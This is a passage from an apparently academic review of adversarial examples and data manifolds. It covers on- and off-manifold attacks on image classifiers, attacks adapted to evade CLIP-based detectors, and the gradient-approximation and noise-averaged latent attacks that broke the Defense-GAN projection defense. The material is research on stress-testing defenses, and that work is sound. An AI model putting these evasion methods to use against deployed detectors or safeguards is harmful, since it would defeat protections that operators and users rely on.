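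They then trained 192 networks on images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels and attacked them. For the most robust network at each size, the average squared change per pixel value needed for 90% of attacks to succeed fell as image size increased, by a factor of about 6 for food pictures and more than 20 for the AI-generated ones.

That measure partly reflects how they defined the size of an attack. The larger images have 39 times as many pixel values, so the total ℓ2 length of the change grew, by a factor of about 2.6 for food and 1.3 for the AI-generated pictures. Attacks became easier relative to the size of the image, but not in absolute ℓ2 distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks. A sharper copy of a photograph may have many more pixels without a much higher intrinsic dimension. The attacks were also not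 restricted to the manifold, so they may have exploited the off-manifold directions that the extra pixels add.

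## Do adversarial examples for real images lie on the manifold or off it?

Ordinary attacks on image classifiers almost always produce examples off the manifold, because the smallest change that causes an error moves the image away from realistic ones. But classifiers also make errors on the manifold, and an attacker who searches along it can find them. Stutz and colleagues reported both findings in 2018. Later researchers have mostly agreed, but they disagree about how much of a classifier's weakness comes from errors on the manifold.

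### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS to measure how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold. Like the concentric spheres, FONTS has a known manifold, but it looks more like real images. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, drawn as 28 × 28 pixel images. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts. The letter, the typeface and six transformation numbers fully determine the image, so each letter in each typeface has a six-dimensional surface of possible images within a 784-dimensional space. Every step of the drawing is differentiable, so gradient descent can search this surface directly.

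The classifiers were small convolutional networks, trained on between 250 and 40,000 images. Stutz and colleagues attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that increase the loss and pulls the image back whenever the perturbation exceeds its budget. For each of 4,377 adversarial examples, they then searched for the nearest image on the manifold, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The nearest image was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the length of the perturbation, which means the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle.

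They found the same on EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST. Because the true manifold of EMNIST is unknown, they approximated it around each test image by the flat subspace that passes through the image and 50 near neighbours.

A right angle between a perturbation and the manifold is not very surprising, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. A random perturbation of a 784-pixel image has, on average, 50/784 of its squared length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace, so its distance from that subspace is about 97% of its length. If the nearest errors lay on the manifold, ordinary attacks would favour directions along it, but the measurements show that they do not.

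Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, explain why the angle should be close to 90 degrees even without this effect. Training pushes the loss towards zero on realistic images. If the expected loss g is constant on the manifold M near an image x, its slope is zero in every direction v that runs along M:

∇g(x) · v = 0

If the loss is constant along the manifold, any nonzero gradient is perpendicular to it, so an attack that follows the gradient moves off the manifold. This explains why gradient attacks usually miss errors on the manifold, but it does not rule out such errors, because the loss is not constant where they occur.

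These results support projection as a defense. On FONTS, an ideal projection would turn nearly every ordinary adversarial example back into the original image. A real defense would face a harder search, though, because it would not be given the letter or typeface.

### Searching along the manifold

To find errors on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed an image's latent code instead of its pixels. An encoder first turns the image x into a code z. The attack then looks for the change ζ to that code that most increases the classifier's loss L:

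maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

Here dec is the decoder, which acts as the generator, f is the classifier and y is the true label. No entry of the code could change by more than η = 0.3. The decoder's output stays on the decoder's own manifold however the code is changed. On FONTS the decoder is the drawing program itself, so the altered images lie on the true manifold and the letter stays the same.

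No such program exists for EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures or CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the classifier had to sort into male and female. For these datasets, Stutz and colleagues used the per-class generators described earlier. Each was a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained against a second network, as in a GAN, to sharpen its pictures, and each latent code had only ten numbers.

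The attack found on-manifold adversarial examples for all four datasets. They were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the image more. The changes also made visual sense. On FONTS they were shifts, rotations and similar transformations of the letter. One EMNIST example removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and one Fashion-MNIST example removed the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the learned manifolds are approximate and that some of the images are not strictly on the true manifold. Some altered letters were misshapen, and most of the CelebA examples were not very realistic. FONTS is therefore the best evidence that these errors exist on a true manifold. The CelebA results mainly show errors on a learned manifold, some of which the generator may have caused.

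### Are these examples ordinary generalization errors?

A generalization error is a mistake on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are just generalization errors, because the data distribution could have produced them. It would never produce an off-manifold example, so a classifier's accuracy on normal data is weak evidence of how it handles one.

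If Stutz and colleagues are right, a classifier that generalizes better should resist on-manifold attacks better but do no better against ordinary attacks. They tested this by varying the amount of training data. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier had labelled the original image correctly, so existing test errors could not inflate the success rate. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the on-manifold success rate fell together. The link was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to the generator.

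Stutz and colleagues found that the success rate of ordinary attacks barely depended on test error. For one type of network, it stayed near 100% however well the network generalized, unless they had trained the network on adversarial examples. The overall pattern also held for two attacks that measure perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. More training data therefore did little against ordinary attacks, which projection can remove, but it did help against on-manifold attacks, which projection cannot remove.

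The claim that on-manifold examples are generalization errors is in one sense true by definition, since any error on the manifold is an error on data that could occur. But an attacker cares how close errors are to typical inputs, and test error measures only how common they are. On the concentric spheres dataset, a network that made no errors on 20 million test points still had errors close to typical points. Low test error is therefore weak evidence that a projection defense is safe.

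Stutz and colleagues also used the link between the two to try to improve accuracy. They trained classifiers on the images that the latent attack produced, which they call on-manifold adversarial training. On FONTS this lowered the test error substantially, especially with few training images. A learned VAE-GAN worked about as well as the true decoder. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generators were poorer.

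They got the benefit back on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST by letting the attack shift, shear, scale and rotate the image, without a generator. This also worked better than training on random transformations. Training on ordinary adversarial examples made learning harder. On FONTS, it took about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the same accuracy.

### A decision boundary that follows the manifold

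In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation for why the nearest errors lie off the manifold. They argue that early in training, the boundary between two classes moves close to the manifold and runs alongside it, and that it then bends slightly around the training images, passing just below those of one class and just above those of the other. The bends can stay shallow if the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, but then a tiny step in that direction crosses the boundary. The classifier sign(x₁ + 3x₂) described earlier is a simple two-dimensional example of this weakness.

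Shamir and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used an autoencoder to approximate the manifold and treated it as flat around each test image, which let them split an ordinary adversarial perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part was almost enough on its own to change the label, while the part along the manifold barely affected the network's output.

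An attack forced to stay off the manifold needed only slightly larger changes than an unrestricted attack, while one forced to stay on it needed much larger changes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these on-manifold changes began to resemble the new class. In one case, the attack shortened an aeroplane's wings and coloured it like a bird. Enough changes of this kind might turn the picture into one of a bird, and "bird" would then be the correct label.

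On ImageNet, the on-manifold changes were again much larger than the unrestricted ones, but this time they were too small to notice because an ImageNet picture has so many pixels. If the flat approximation is reasonable, an attacker can stay on the manifold of large photographs without visibly changing what they show.

### How much of the weakness lies on the manifold?

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) examines how far on-manifold examples account for classifiers' poor performance under attack. It approximates these examples in two ways. The first changes the latent code of a generator that also takes the class as an input, much as in the FONTS experiments. The table compares this method with ordinary PGD and shows the classifier's accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. "Adversarial"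 training means training on ordinary PGD examples.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Ordinary attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

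Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often against both standard and adversarially trained classifiers. For standard classifiers, the table supports this only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is two percentage points. For adversarially trained classifiers, the gap is large on all three datasets. Training against ordinary attacks gave little protection against latent ones, and vice versa. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on latent attacks kept only 3.2% accuracy under an ordinary attack.

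However, the two attacks did not have comparable limits. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, while the latent attack could change the code by up to 0.1, a limit Xiao and colleagues chose by looking at the quality of the generated images. They note that a small change to the code can greatly change the image. Some of the damage may also come from the generator, since the classifier receives a reconstructed image even if the attacker does not change the code. The table therefore shows that latent attacks work, but not that the errors they find are closer than others.

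The second method deals with the budget problem. It perturbs the original image, but only along the directions in which training images of that class vary most. Xiao and colleagues compared this with an attack limited to the directions in which the images vary least. Against a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, using the top 500 directions reduced accuracy to 12%, using the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%, and using all 3,072 reduced it to 5%.

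These results suggest that directions typical of real images are at least as useful to an attacker as an equal number of atypical ones. But the manifold may have only a few dozen dimensions, far fewer than the 500 directions allowed here. A curved manifold can extend in hundreds of straight directions, yet most combinations of those directions do not give a realistic image. The bottom 500 are also only a small part of the off-manifold directions available to an ordinary attacker.

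For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, Xiao and colleagues report 58.7% accuracy under the on-manifold attack and 66.4% under the off-manifold attack, each using 1,000 directions, and conclude that the on-manifold attack is stronger. They also report 73.2% accuracy under an attack that could use every direction. With the same budget, this unrestricted attack should lower accuracy at least as much as either restricted one, so the budgets probably differed. This comparison therefore deserves less weight than the one for the standard classifier.

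Xiao and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. If the data lie exactly in a q-dimensional subspace, a perturbation that leaves the subspace increases the loss without limit, while the strongest perturbation within it increases the loss by a finite amount that grows with q. Adversarial training searches for the highest loss within a limit on perturbation size, so it keeps choosing off-manifold examples and rarely includes on-manifold ones. The loss in this model measures how improbable an input is, not whether the classifier mislabels it, so the theorem is only a rough guide to real networks. It is consistent with the large gap they measured in adversarially trained classifiers.

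### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold and that on-manifold examples are harder to find. Xiao and colleagues report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often. These findings can both be true because the first concerns the direction of the shortest attack, while the second concerns how often an attack succeeds with a separately chosen latent budget. The theory in the second paper also predicts that an ordinary attack will leave the manifold. A standard classifier's nearest errors lie off the manifold, but it also has errors on it. Adversarial training mainly pushes the off-manifold errors further away, which leaves the on-manifold ones as the easier target.

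Results on training also appear to conflict. On-manifold adversarial training improved accuracy in the FONTS experiments, but in experiments by Xiao and colleagues it cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.8% to 78.9% and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 78.1%. Stutz and colleagues had said that the benefit depends on how realistic the generated examples are, which might explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues also used different latent budgets for the two datasets, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet, which might explain it too.

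### How much of image space a network recognises

Networks have an enormous amount of room for error off the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% probability, which they call the network's "perceptual manifold" for that class. This set differs from the data manifold because it depends on the network's classifications and includes inputs that no human would recognise.

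To sample this set for, say, the class "cat", they started from an image of pure random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to make the network more confident that it was a cat. They stopped once the probability passed 90%. After collecting many such images, they measured how widely these spread with the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples in one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and D if they vary equally in every direction.

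The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, and about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than a human would.

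The search began from noise that already varied equally in all directions, and for non-robust networks it did not have to move far, so its samples would naturally have a ratio near 3,072. The figure of 3,060 is therefore best read as evidence that almost any noise image has a confidently labelled "cat" nearby. This is still a serious weakness, and it is the one that matters for the argument, because if the "cat" region comes close to every point in image space, it comes close to every picture of a dog.

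They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. In more robust networks, participation ratios were lower, and both noise images and natural images had to move further to reach the region for a class. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, far above that of natural images. Nearly all the samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as a deer, a dog or a horse. These came from classes with comparatively low ratios, between 80 and 307.

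A correlation across 18 networks does not prove that a smaller region makes a network robust, since training against attacks could produce both the smaller region and the robustness. A good projection defense would replace nearly all of these noise-like inputs with realistic images before they reached the classifier. But it would not correct errors within the small set of natural images, and Salvatore and colleagues cite on-manifold examples as a reason why leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial vulnerability.

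### Evidence from vision-language models

The same pattern appears in models that learn from images and captions together. The best known, CLIP, turns both into lists of numbers called embeddings and matches an image to the caption with the most similar embedding. Salvatore and colleagues found participation ratios above 135,000 out of 150,528 for CLIP, compared with about 20 for natural images. The ratio was just as high when the caption was a string of random letters.

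*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP's embeddings of attacked images vary more in directions in which embeddings of clean images vary little. A simple detector can exploit this by measuring the average distance from an image's embedding to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. On five classification datasets, with one version of CLIP, this distance was larger for a random attacked image than for a random clean one between 99.65% and 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

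An embedding's position is indirect evidence of whether an image is on the data manifold. An image on the manifold would have an embedding among those of clean images, so an embedding far from all of them suggests that the image is off the manifold. An embedding near them does not show that the image is on the manifold, because an unrealistic image can also have a normal embedding.

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) showed that random noise can move such embeddings back. Across eight datasets, an attack with a budget of 4/255 cut CLIP's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding random noise of up to 48/255 to the attacked images restored accuracy to 60.5% and moved their embeddings towards those of clean images given the same noise. Malik and colleagues suggest that attacks push an image into a small, fragile region off the manifold, and that strong noise can push it back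 out. In two versions of CLIP trained on adversarial examples, noise affected attacked and clean images in much the same way, so the effect may depend on a kind of weakness left by ordinary training.

### Would an informed attacker stay off the manifold?

A defender can fairly object that on-manifold examples are a minor problem. The usual attacks move images off the manifold, often almost at a right angle, and projection handles those attacks well. An attacker who doesn't know about the defense will probably fail. One who does must find a larger change to the image, and may not find one within a tight perturbation budget.

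This objection holds only if the attacker's method stays fixed. Searching the latent code takes the same kind of gradient steps as an ordinary attack, and anyone with a suitable generator can do it. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues adapted their attacks to the detector by adding a term that rewarded embeddings close to those of clean images. On two collections of captioned photographs, the nearest-neighbour detector's score for CLIP fell from above 99% to between 60% and 74%. They describe their approach as robust to such attacks, but that description fits better for another version of the detector, which examines several layers of the network. That version still scored between 84% and 95% on one of the collections, but fell as low as 32% on the other. Malik and colleagues tested only attackers who did not know about the added noise, so their 60.5% may not hold against attackers who do.

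A better argument for projection is that it could still help by forcing attackers to make changes that exceed the budget. Fawzi and colleagues found that an attack limited to generated CIFAR-10 images needed changes several times larger than an unrestricted attack did. For the most fragile quarter of images, however, these changes were still under 1% of an image's typical length, while changing every colour value by 8/255 amounts to several percent of that length. Some of the new predictions may have been correct, and real images may behave differently from generated ones. Even so, these results suggest that projection makes attacks harder but still possible. Shamir and colleagues also found on-manifold changes on ImageNet that were too small to notice, which is consistent with this.

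This affects how researchers should test a projection defense. If they use only ordinary attacks, they mostly measure how well the defense removes the examples it was designed to remove, and the robust accuracy they measure will be higher than it would be against an attacker who searches the manifold.

Some attackers have a reason to stay near the manifold even when they don't expect a defense to project their inputs onto it. An attacker without access to the target's weights usually builds examples on a substitute network and hopes they also fool the target. According to *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), ordinary attacks drift off the manifold and exploit quirks of the substitute that the target does not share. The paper proposes suppressing the off-manifold part of the perturbation while staying within the same budget.

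## What happened when Defense-GAN was attacked on its own manifold?

Defense-GAN reported accuracy above 91% on MNIST under every white-box attack it tried. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues found images that Defense-GAN's own generator can produce and that would fool the defense if its projection were perfect, but the real projection was too inexact for them to work. In 2019 Jalal and colleagues searched the generator's possible outputs for images that still fooled the defense despite the inexact projection, and reduced its accuracy to 3%.

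### The accuracy first reported

Defense-GAN searches for the latent code z that best reproduces an input x. On MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues started this search from 10 random codes and took 200 gradient steps from each. They gave the best reconstruction to a classifier trained on such reconstructions.

The Defense-GAN paper tested four classifiers against three white-box attacks. The first was the single gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second made a small random change before taking the same kind of step. The third, the Carlini-Wagner attack, looks for a small ℓ2 change that causes an error. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four classifiers.

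| Attack | No defense | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 2.2% to 33.1% | 95.6% to 98.9% |
| Random change, then single step | 1.7% to 17.9% | 94.4% to 98.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.2% to 14.1% | 91.6% to 98.9% |

Samangouei and colleagues put these results down to the difficulty of computing gradients through the search. Each step of the search has the form

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₖ) − x‖²,

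where η is the step size, and it depends on the code from the step before. To find out how a change in x affects the final reconstruction, an attacker has to differentiate through all 200 steps, and they argued that this becomes prohibitive as the number of steps grows. As evidence, they noted that one classifier's accuracy under the single-step attack was 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200. But a longer search also reconstructs clean digits better. For another classifier, accuracy without any attack rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range, so much of the gain may have nothing to do with resisting attacks.

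The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded in fewer than 5% of cases against the strongest classifier, which suggested that the attack wasn't working properly. It had no limit on how much it could change an image, so a working version should have succeeded every time, if necessary by turning a 3 into a 7. Athalye and colleagues concluded that differentiating through the unrolled search breaks the gradients.

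### Evaluation A: an attack on a perfect projection

In the first of two evaluations, Athalye and colleagues left the projection out. They assumed that Defense-GAN projects perfectly, so they needed only a generated image that was close to the test image x and that the classifier got wrong. To find one, they solved

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to x. The second is a loss that falls as the classifier's output moves towards a wrong label, and the constant c balances the two. The search starts from the code whose image is nearest to x. The gradient passes through the generator once, rather than through hundreds of projection steps, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The attack ran for 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute.

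The attack succeeded on every image. The average ℓ2 change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the same classifier without a defense, and Athalye and colleagues give the ratio as 1.46. With pixel values between 0 and 1, turning two pixels from black to white gives an ℓ2 change of 1.4, and turning four or five gives 2.0 to 2.2.

This suggests that even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would force attacks on this classifier to be only about one and a half times as large. The true factor could be lower because Evaluation A includes only generated images, and an image off the learned manifold may succeed at as little as half the distance, by the bound derived earlier. Part of the 2.1 is also reconstruction error, since the generator cannot match most test digits exactly.

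These images lie on the learned manifold by construction, though not necessarily on the data manifold. Athalye and colleagues count an image as adversarial if it is close to x and the classifier does not give it x's true label, so they assume that an image this close to x still shows the same digit.

### Why these images did not fool the real defense

When Athalye and colleagues ran the images through the actual Defense-GAN, the attack failed. Defense-GAN's search often ends at a different code from the one that produced the image, so the fixed-point argument does not apply.

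Samangouei and colleagues found that, with 100 steps and a single random start, a classifier labelled only 70% of clean digits correctly after projection, compared with 99.7% with 20 random starts. A single search therefore often ended at an image that the classifier mislabelled. Taking the best of several searches makes this much less common, but the result is still an approximation.

Evaluation A was especially sensitive to such errors because it looks for the nearest misclassified image, which usually lies just past the classifier's decision boundary. If the projection returns a slightly different image, the classifier can easily label that image correctly.

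### Evaluation B: approximating the gradient

For the second evaluation, Athalye and colleagues attacked the real system with a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It generalises the shortcut that broke PixelDefend: when computing the gradient, the attacker replaces any step that has no useful derivative with a similar step that has one. For a purifier g that returns something close to its input, the simplest replacement is a step that changes nothing, which gives

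∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

The method works only if the attacker keeps the real purifier when computing the output. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack on PixelDefend was completely ineffective when they removed the purifier from both the output and gradient computations.

Against Defense-GAN, BPDA reduced accuracy to 55%. The successful attacks changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 4.0, equivalent to turning 16 pixels from black to white. The paper reports this limit as 0.0051 because it divides the distance by the 784 pixels in an MNIST image.

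The earlier two-dimensional example helps explain why BPDA did so much worse here than on PixelDefend. The manifold is the horizontal axis, the classifier's score is x₁ + 3x₂, and the projection sets x₂ to zero. The defended system's score is therefore x₁, and its true gradient is (1, 0). BPDA ignores the projection and uses (1, 3). From the point (0.4, 0), an attacker who knows the true gradient moves 0.4 to the left. An attacker using BPDA also moves 1.2 downwards, so the total change is about 1.26. BPDA points towards an error, but it uses most of the perturbation budget on movement that the projection removes.

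A generator with fewer latent dimensions should make this worse, because a larger part of the gradient then points off the manifold. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in 2020, when they compared BPDA with an attack of their own. Their attack first runs the full search for the best code. It then takes five steps away from that code and five steps back, and differentiates only through the five steps back. In tests on telling the digit 3 from the digit 5, the average changes needed to fool Defense-GAN were as follows:

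| Latent dimensions | BPDA | Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 5.76 |
| 16 | 9.24 | 5.64 |
| 32 | 7.13 | 5.57 |

They scaled pixel values to range from −1 to 1, which doubles all lengths compared with the figures above. They suspect BPDA worked as well as it did in 2018 only because Athalye and colleagues used a powerful generator with 128 latent dimensions.

The 55% was therefore a weak basis for calling Defense-GAN robust, and Athalye and colleagues did not treat it as one. They noted beside the figure that the principle behind the defense has 0% accuracy and that imperfections cause the theoretically best attack to fail. In the slides for their 2018 conference talk, they listed Defense-GAN as only partially broken and suggested it as a challenge for others. Some readers drew a more favourable conclusion. *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for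 Adversarial Resilience* (2019) says that Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy because it does not rely on obfuscated gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had listed it among the seven defenses that do.

### Pairs of generated images

Jalal and colleagues tried to attack Defense-GAN on its own manifold. They began with a more general problem: how far apart the reconstructions of a real image and its attacked copy can be.

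Let x be a real image and x′ an attacked version at a distance of at most e, the perturbation budget. Suppose the defense rejects any input that lies further than h from its reconstruction, where h is at least the generator's reconstruction error on ordinary images. If the defense accepts both inputs and reconstructs them as G(z) and G(z′), the triangle inequality gives

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ h + e + h = 2h + e

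So if an attack changes the defended system's answer, the classifier must give different labels to two generated images that are at most 2h + e apart. This bound holds for whatever code the search returns, even if that code doesn't give the nearest generated image, provided the reconstruction is close enough to pass the threshold.

In the version Samangouei and colleagues tested for accuracy, Defense-GAN classifies every input and has no such threshold. A similar bound still holds if its projection is perfect. G(z′) is then at least as close to x′ as G(z) is, and G(z) is at most h + e from x′, so the two images are at most 2h + 2e apart. Jalal and colleagues use this limit when they train classifiers with their attack. If the generator has no reconstruction error, the bound reduces to the 2e derived earlier.

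The attack searches for such pairs directly:

maximise over z and z′: loss(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2h + e

Here C is the classifier, and the loss measures the difference between its two outputs. Jalal and colleagues call this the "overpowered attack" because the attacker has more freedom than usual. They choose both images, neither of which has to come from a dataset, and in effect also what the projection returns. If the largest possible loss were small, no attack within the budget could change the defended system's output by much. But gradient steps on z and z′ may miss the worst pair, so a failed search does not prove that a system is safe.

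A poor generator makes the bound less informative because its reconstruction error is large. This makes 2h + e large, and two images that far apart may really belong to different classes. Searching over codes instead of pixels still makes the problem much smaller and avoids pairs of unrecognizable inputs.

Jalal and colleagues also tried the pair search on 64 × 64 pixel CelebA photographs, again with a male-or-female classifier. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs were close enough to count, and the classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of those. The faces in a pair often differed slightly in ways that matter for the label, such as facial hair or wider eyes. In the first version of the paper, from December 2017, they wrote that even people often found the gender ambiguous. When it is ambiguous, different labels show that the classifier's answer changes abruptly, but not that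 either answer is wrong.

The results table in the 2019 version gives plain Invert and Classify an accuracy of 0% under this attack on CelebA. But according to the paper's text, the complete system gave both images in every pair the same label, because its projection did not return them exactly. The 0% therefore seems to describe a defense whose projection the attacker controls, much like the perfect projection in Evaluation A, rather than the working defense.

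The 2017 version presented Invert and Classify as a way to protect classifiers, and it also reported that the pairs failed against the complete system. Even then, Jalal and colleagues wrote that they would not want the defense's security to depend on noise from gradient descent.

### Surviving an inexact projection

An attack on Defense-GAN has to start from a given test image x, so the attacker cannot choose both images in a pair. Jalal and colleagues therefore fixed x and searched for one code whose image stayed within the budget. They borrowed expectation over transformation to handle the inexact projection.

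Athalye and colleagues use this technique against defenses that change the input at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random change may be useless for the next, so the attacker increases the average loss over all the changes the defense might make. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a few random samples at each step give a good estimate. Against one defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, ten samples per step were enough.

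For Defense-GAN, Jalal and colleagues used random noise as a stand-in for the projection's errors. Let m(x′) be the highest score the classifier gives to any wrong class, minus its score for the true class. The classifier is wrong about x′ when m(x′) is positive. The attack solves

maximise over z: the average over u of m(G(z) + σu), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ 4.0

where u is a random direction of length 1 and σ sets the amount of noise. Each step averages over 100 random directions. The search starts from the code that best reconstructs x, and a penalty keeps the image within the budget. The attacker repeats the search several times and keeps the best result. Nothing in this procedure runs Defense-GAN's projection or differentiates through it.

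The attack searches for an image that the classifier would still misclassify after a small shift in almost any direction, a margin that Evaluation A lacked. If the projection returns a nearby image instead of the exact one, that image is likely to be misclassified too.

Jalal and colleagues tested the attack on two versions of Defense-GAN's projection. The first, which Athalye and colleagues had used, ran 20,000 gradient steps from each of 20 random starts. Noise of σ = 0.5 was enough to reduce its accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images to 3%. The original version ran 200 steps from each of 10 starts, and its reconstructions vary a lot from run to run. Against this version, the attack tried values of σ from 1 to 3.5 for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. Trying several values gives the attacker more than one chance against a partly random defense, so the 5% may slightly overstate the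 attack's reliability.

It is unclear how much of the success came from the noise, because the new attack also pushed the classifier as far towards a wrong label as a budget of 4.0 allowed. Evaluation A stopped at the nearest error it could find, at an average distance of 2.1. Both the noise and the stronger push would help an image survive a shift. In both attacks, though, the misclassified images were already within the generator's range, and the projection's errors only made them harder to use.

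### Could a defender keep the projection inexact on purpose?

The 5% result suggests that a defender would gain little by keeping the projection errors, even if they defeat some attacks. Once the attacker allowed for more noise, the original, rougher projection was almost as easy to fool as the more exact one.

A rough projection also damages clean images. Samangouei and colleagues measured accuracy on clean MNIST digits and on digits altered by a single-step attack that had been built on a different network:

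| Gradient steps | Clean digits | Attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

Up to about 400 search steps, a better projection improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Beyond that, clean accuracy keeps rising but accuracy under attack falls, because the search starts to reproduce some of the attacker's noise. This was an ordinary attack, not constrained to the learned manifold, so a closer match to the input is not always safer even for the inputs Defense-GAN was designed to handle.

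### Comparing the figures

The papers report perturbation sizes in different ways, so the next table gives the main MNIST results in ordinary ℓ2 units, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Target | Attack | ℓ2 change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | Ordinary | 1.45 on average | 0% |
| Perfect projection | Latent search (Evaluation A) | 2.1 on average | 0% |
| Real Defense-GAN | BPDA (Evaluation B) | at most 4.0 | 55% |
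| Real Defense-GAN | Latent search with noise | at most 4.0 | 3% or 5% |

The first two rows give the average size of a successful attack, and the last two give a limit on size. Athalye and colleagues call 4.0 the maximum change among their successful attacks, but Jalal and colleagues say it was an average, which they adopted as their own maximum. Either way, the comparison between 55% and 3% is fair, because the later attack never had the larger budget.

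A budget of 4.0 is generous for MNIST. Jalal and colleagues used budgets of 1.5 and 2.5 to test their own trained classifiers. A budget of 4.0 allows sixteen pixels to change completely, which is enough to add or remove a short pen stroke, so some of the 97% of attacks that succeeded may have made the digit ambiguous. Evaluation A suggests that many images have errors on the learned manifold well within 4.0, but nobody reported how the real Defense-GAN performs against the noise-averaged attack at a budget of 1.5.

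However, the size of the change cannot explain why Defense-GAN did so well in the original tests. The single-step attack in those tests could move every pixel by 0.3, a total ℓ2 change of up to 8.4, yet accuracy stayed above 95%. A change less than half that size did far more damage when the attacker searched for it among generated images.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes Defense-GAN as broken by Jalal and colleagues' attack, but the evidence comes almost entirely from MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of digits. Athalye and colleagues chose MNIST because Samangouei and colleagues had not claimed that the defense worked on CIFAR-10. On the CelebA faces, projection alone lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 97% to 84%, so a generator good enough for digits may be too poor even for small photographs.

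Chen and colleagues reached a milder verdict than the 3% suggests, finding that Defense-GAN still gave protection comparable to training the classifier on adversarial examples. They tested only two-class problems (the digits 3 versus 5, and CIFAR-10's planes versus horses) and plotted accuracy for 100 images. Errors are probably harder to cause in such problems than among ten digits, because the attacker has only one wrong label to aim for.

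They also found that when their attack succeeded, many of the images the projection returned were not recognisable as any class. Some of Defense-GAN's failures may therefore come from its generator, which can produce images unlike anything in the real data.

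## How does an imperfect generator create errors that projection cannot fix?

Defense-GAN's projection sometimes returned an image of no recognisable class. A better classifier cannot help in such cases, because the image has no correct label. These errors occur because the learned manifold differs from the data manifold. A generator can produce images unlike any real data, or fail to produce some real ones, and fixing one of these problems often makes the other worse.

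### Crossing the gap between two classes

Suppose each image is a single number. Class A fills the interval from −1.5 to −0.5 and class B the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, so a gap of width 1 separates them. The latent code z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The generator G is continuous, and a change in z changes G(z) by at most ten times as much.

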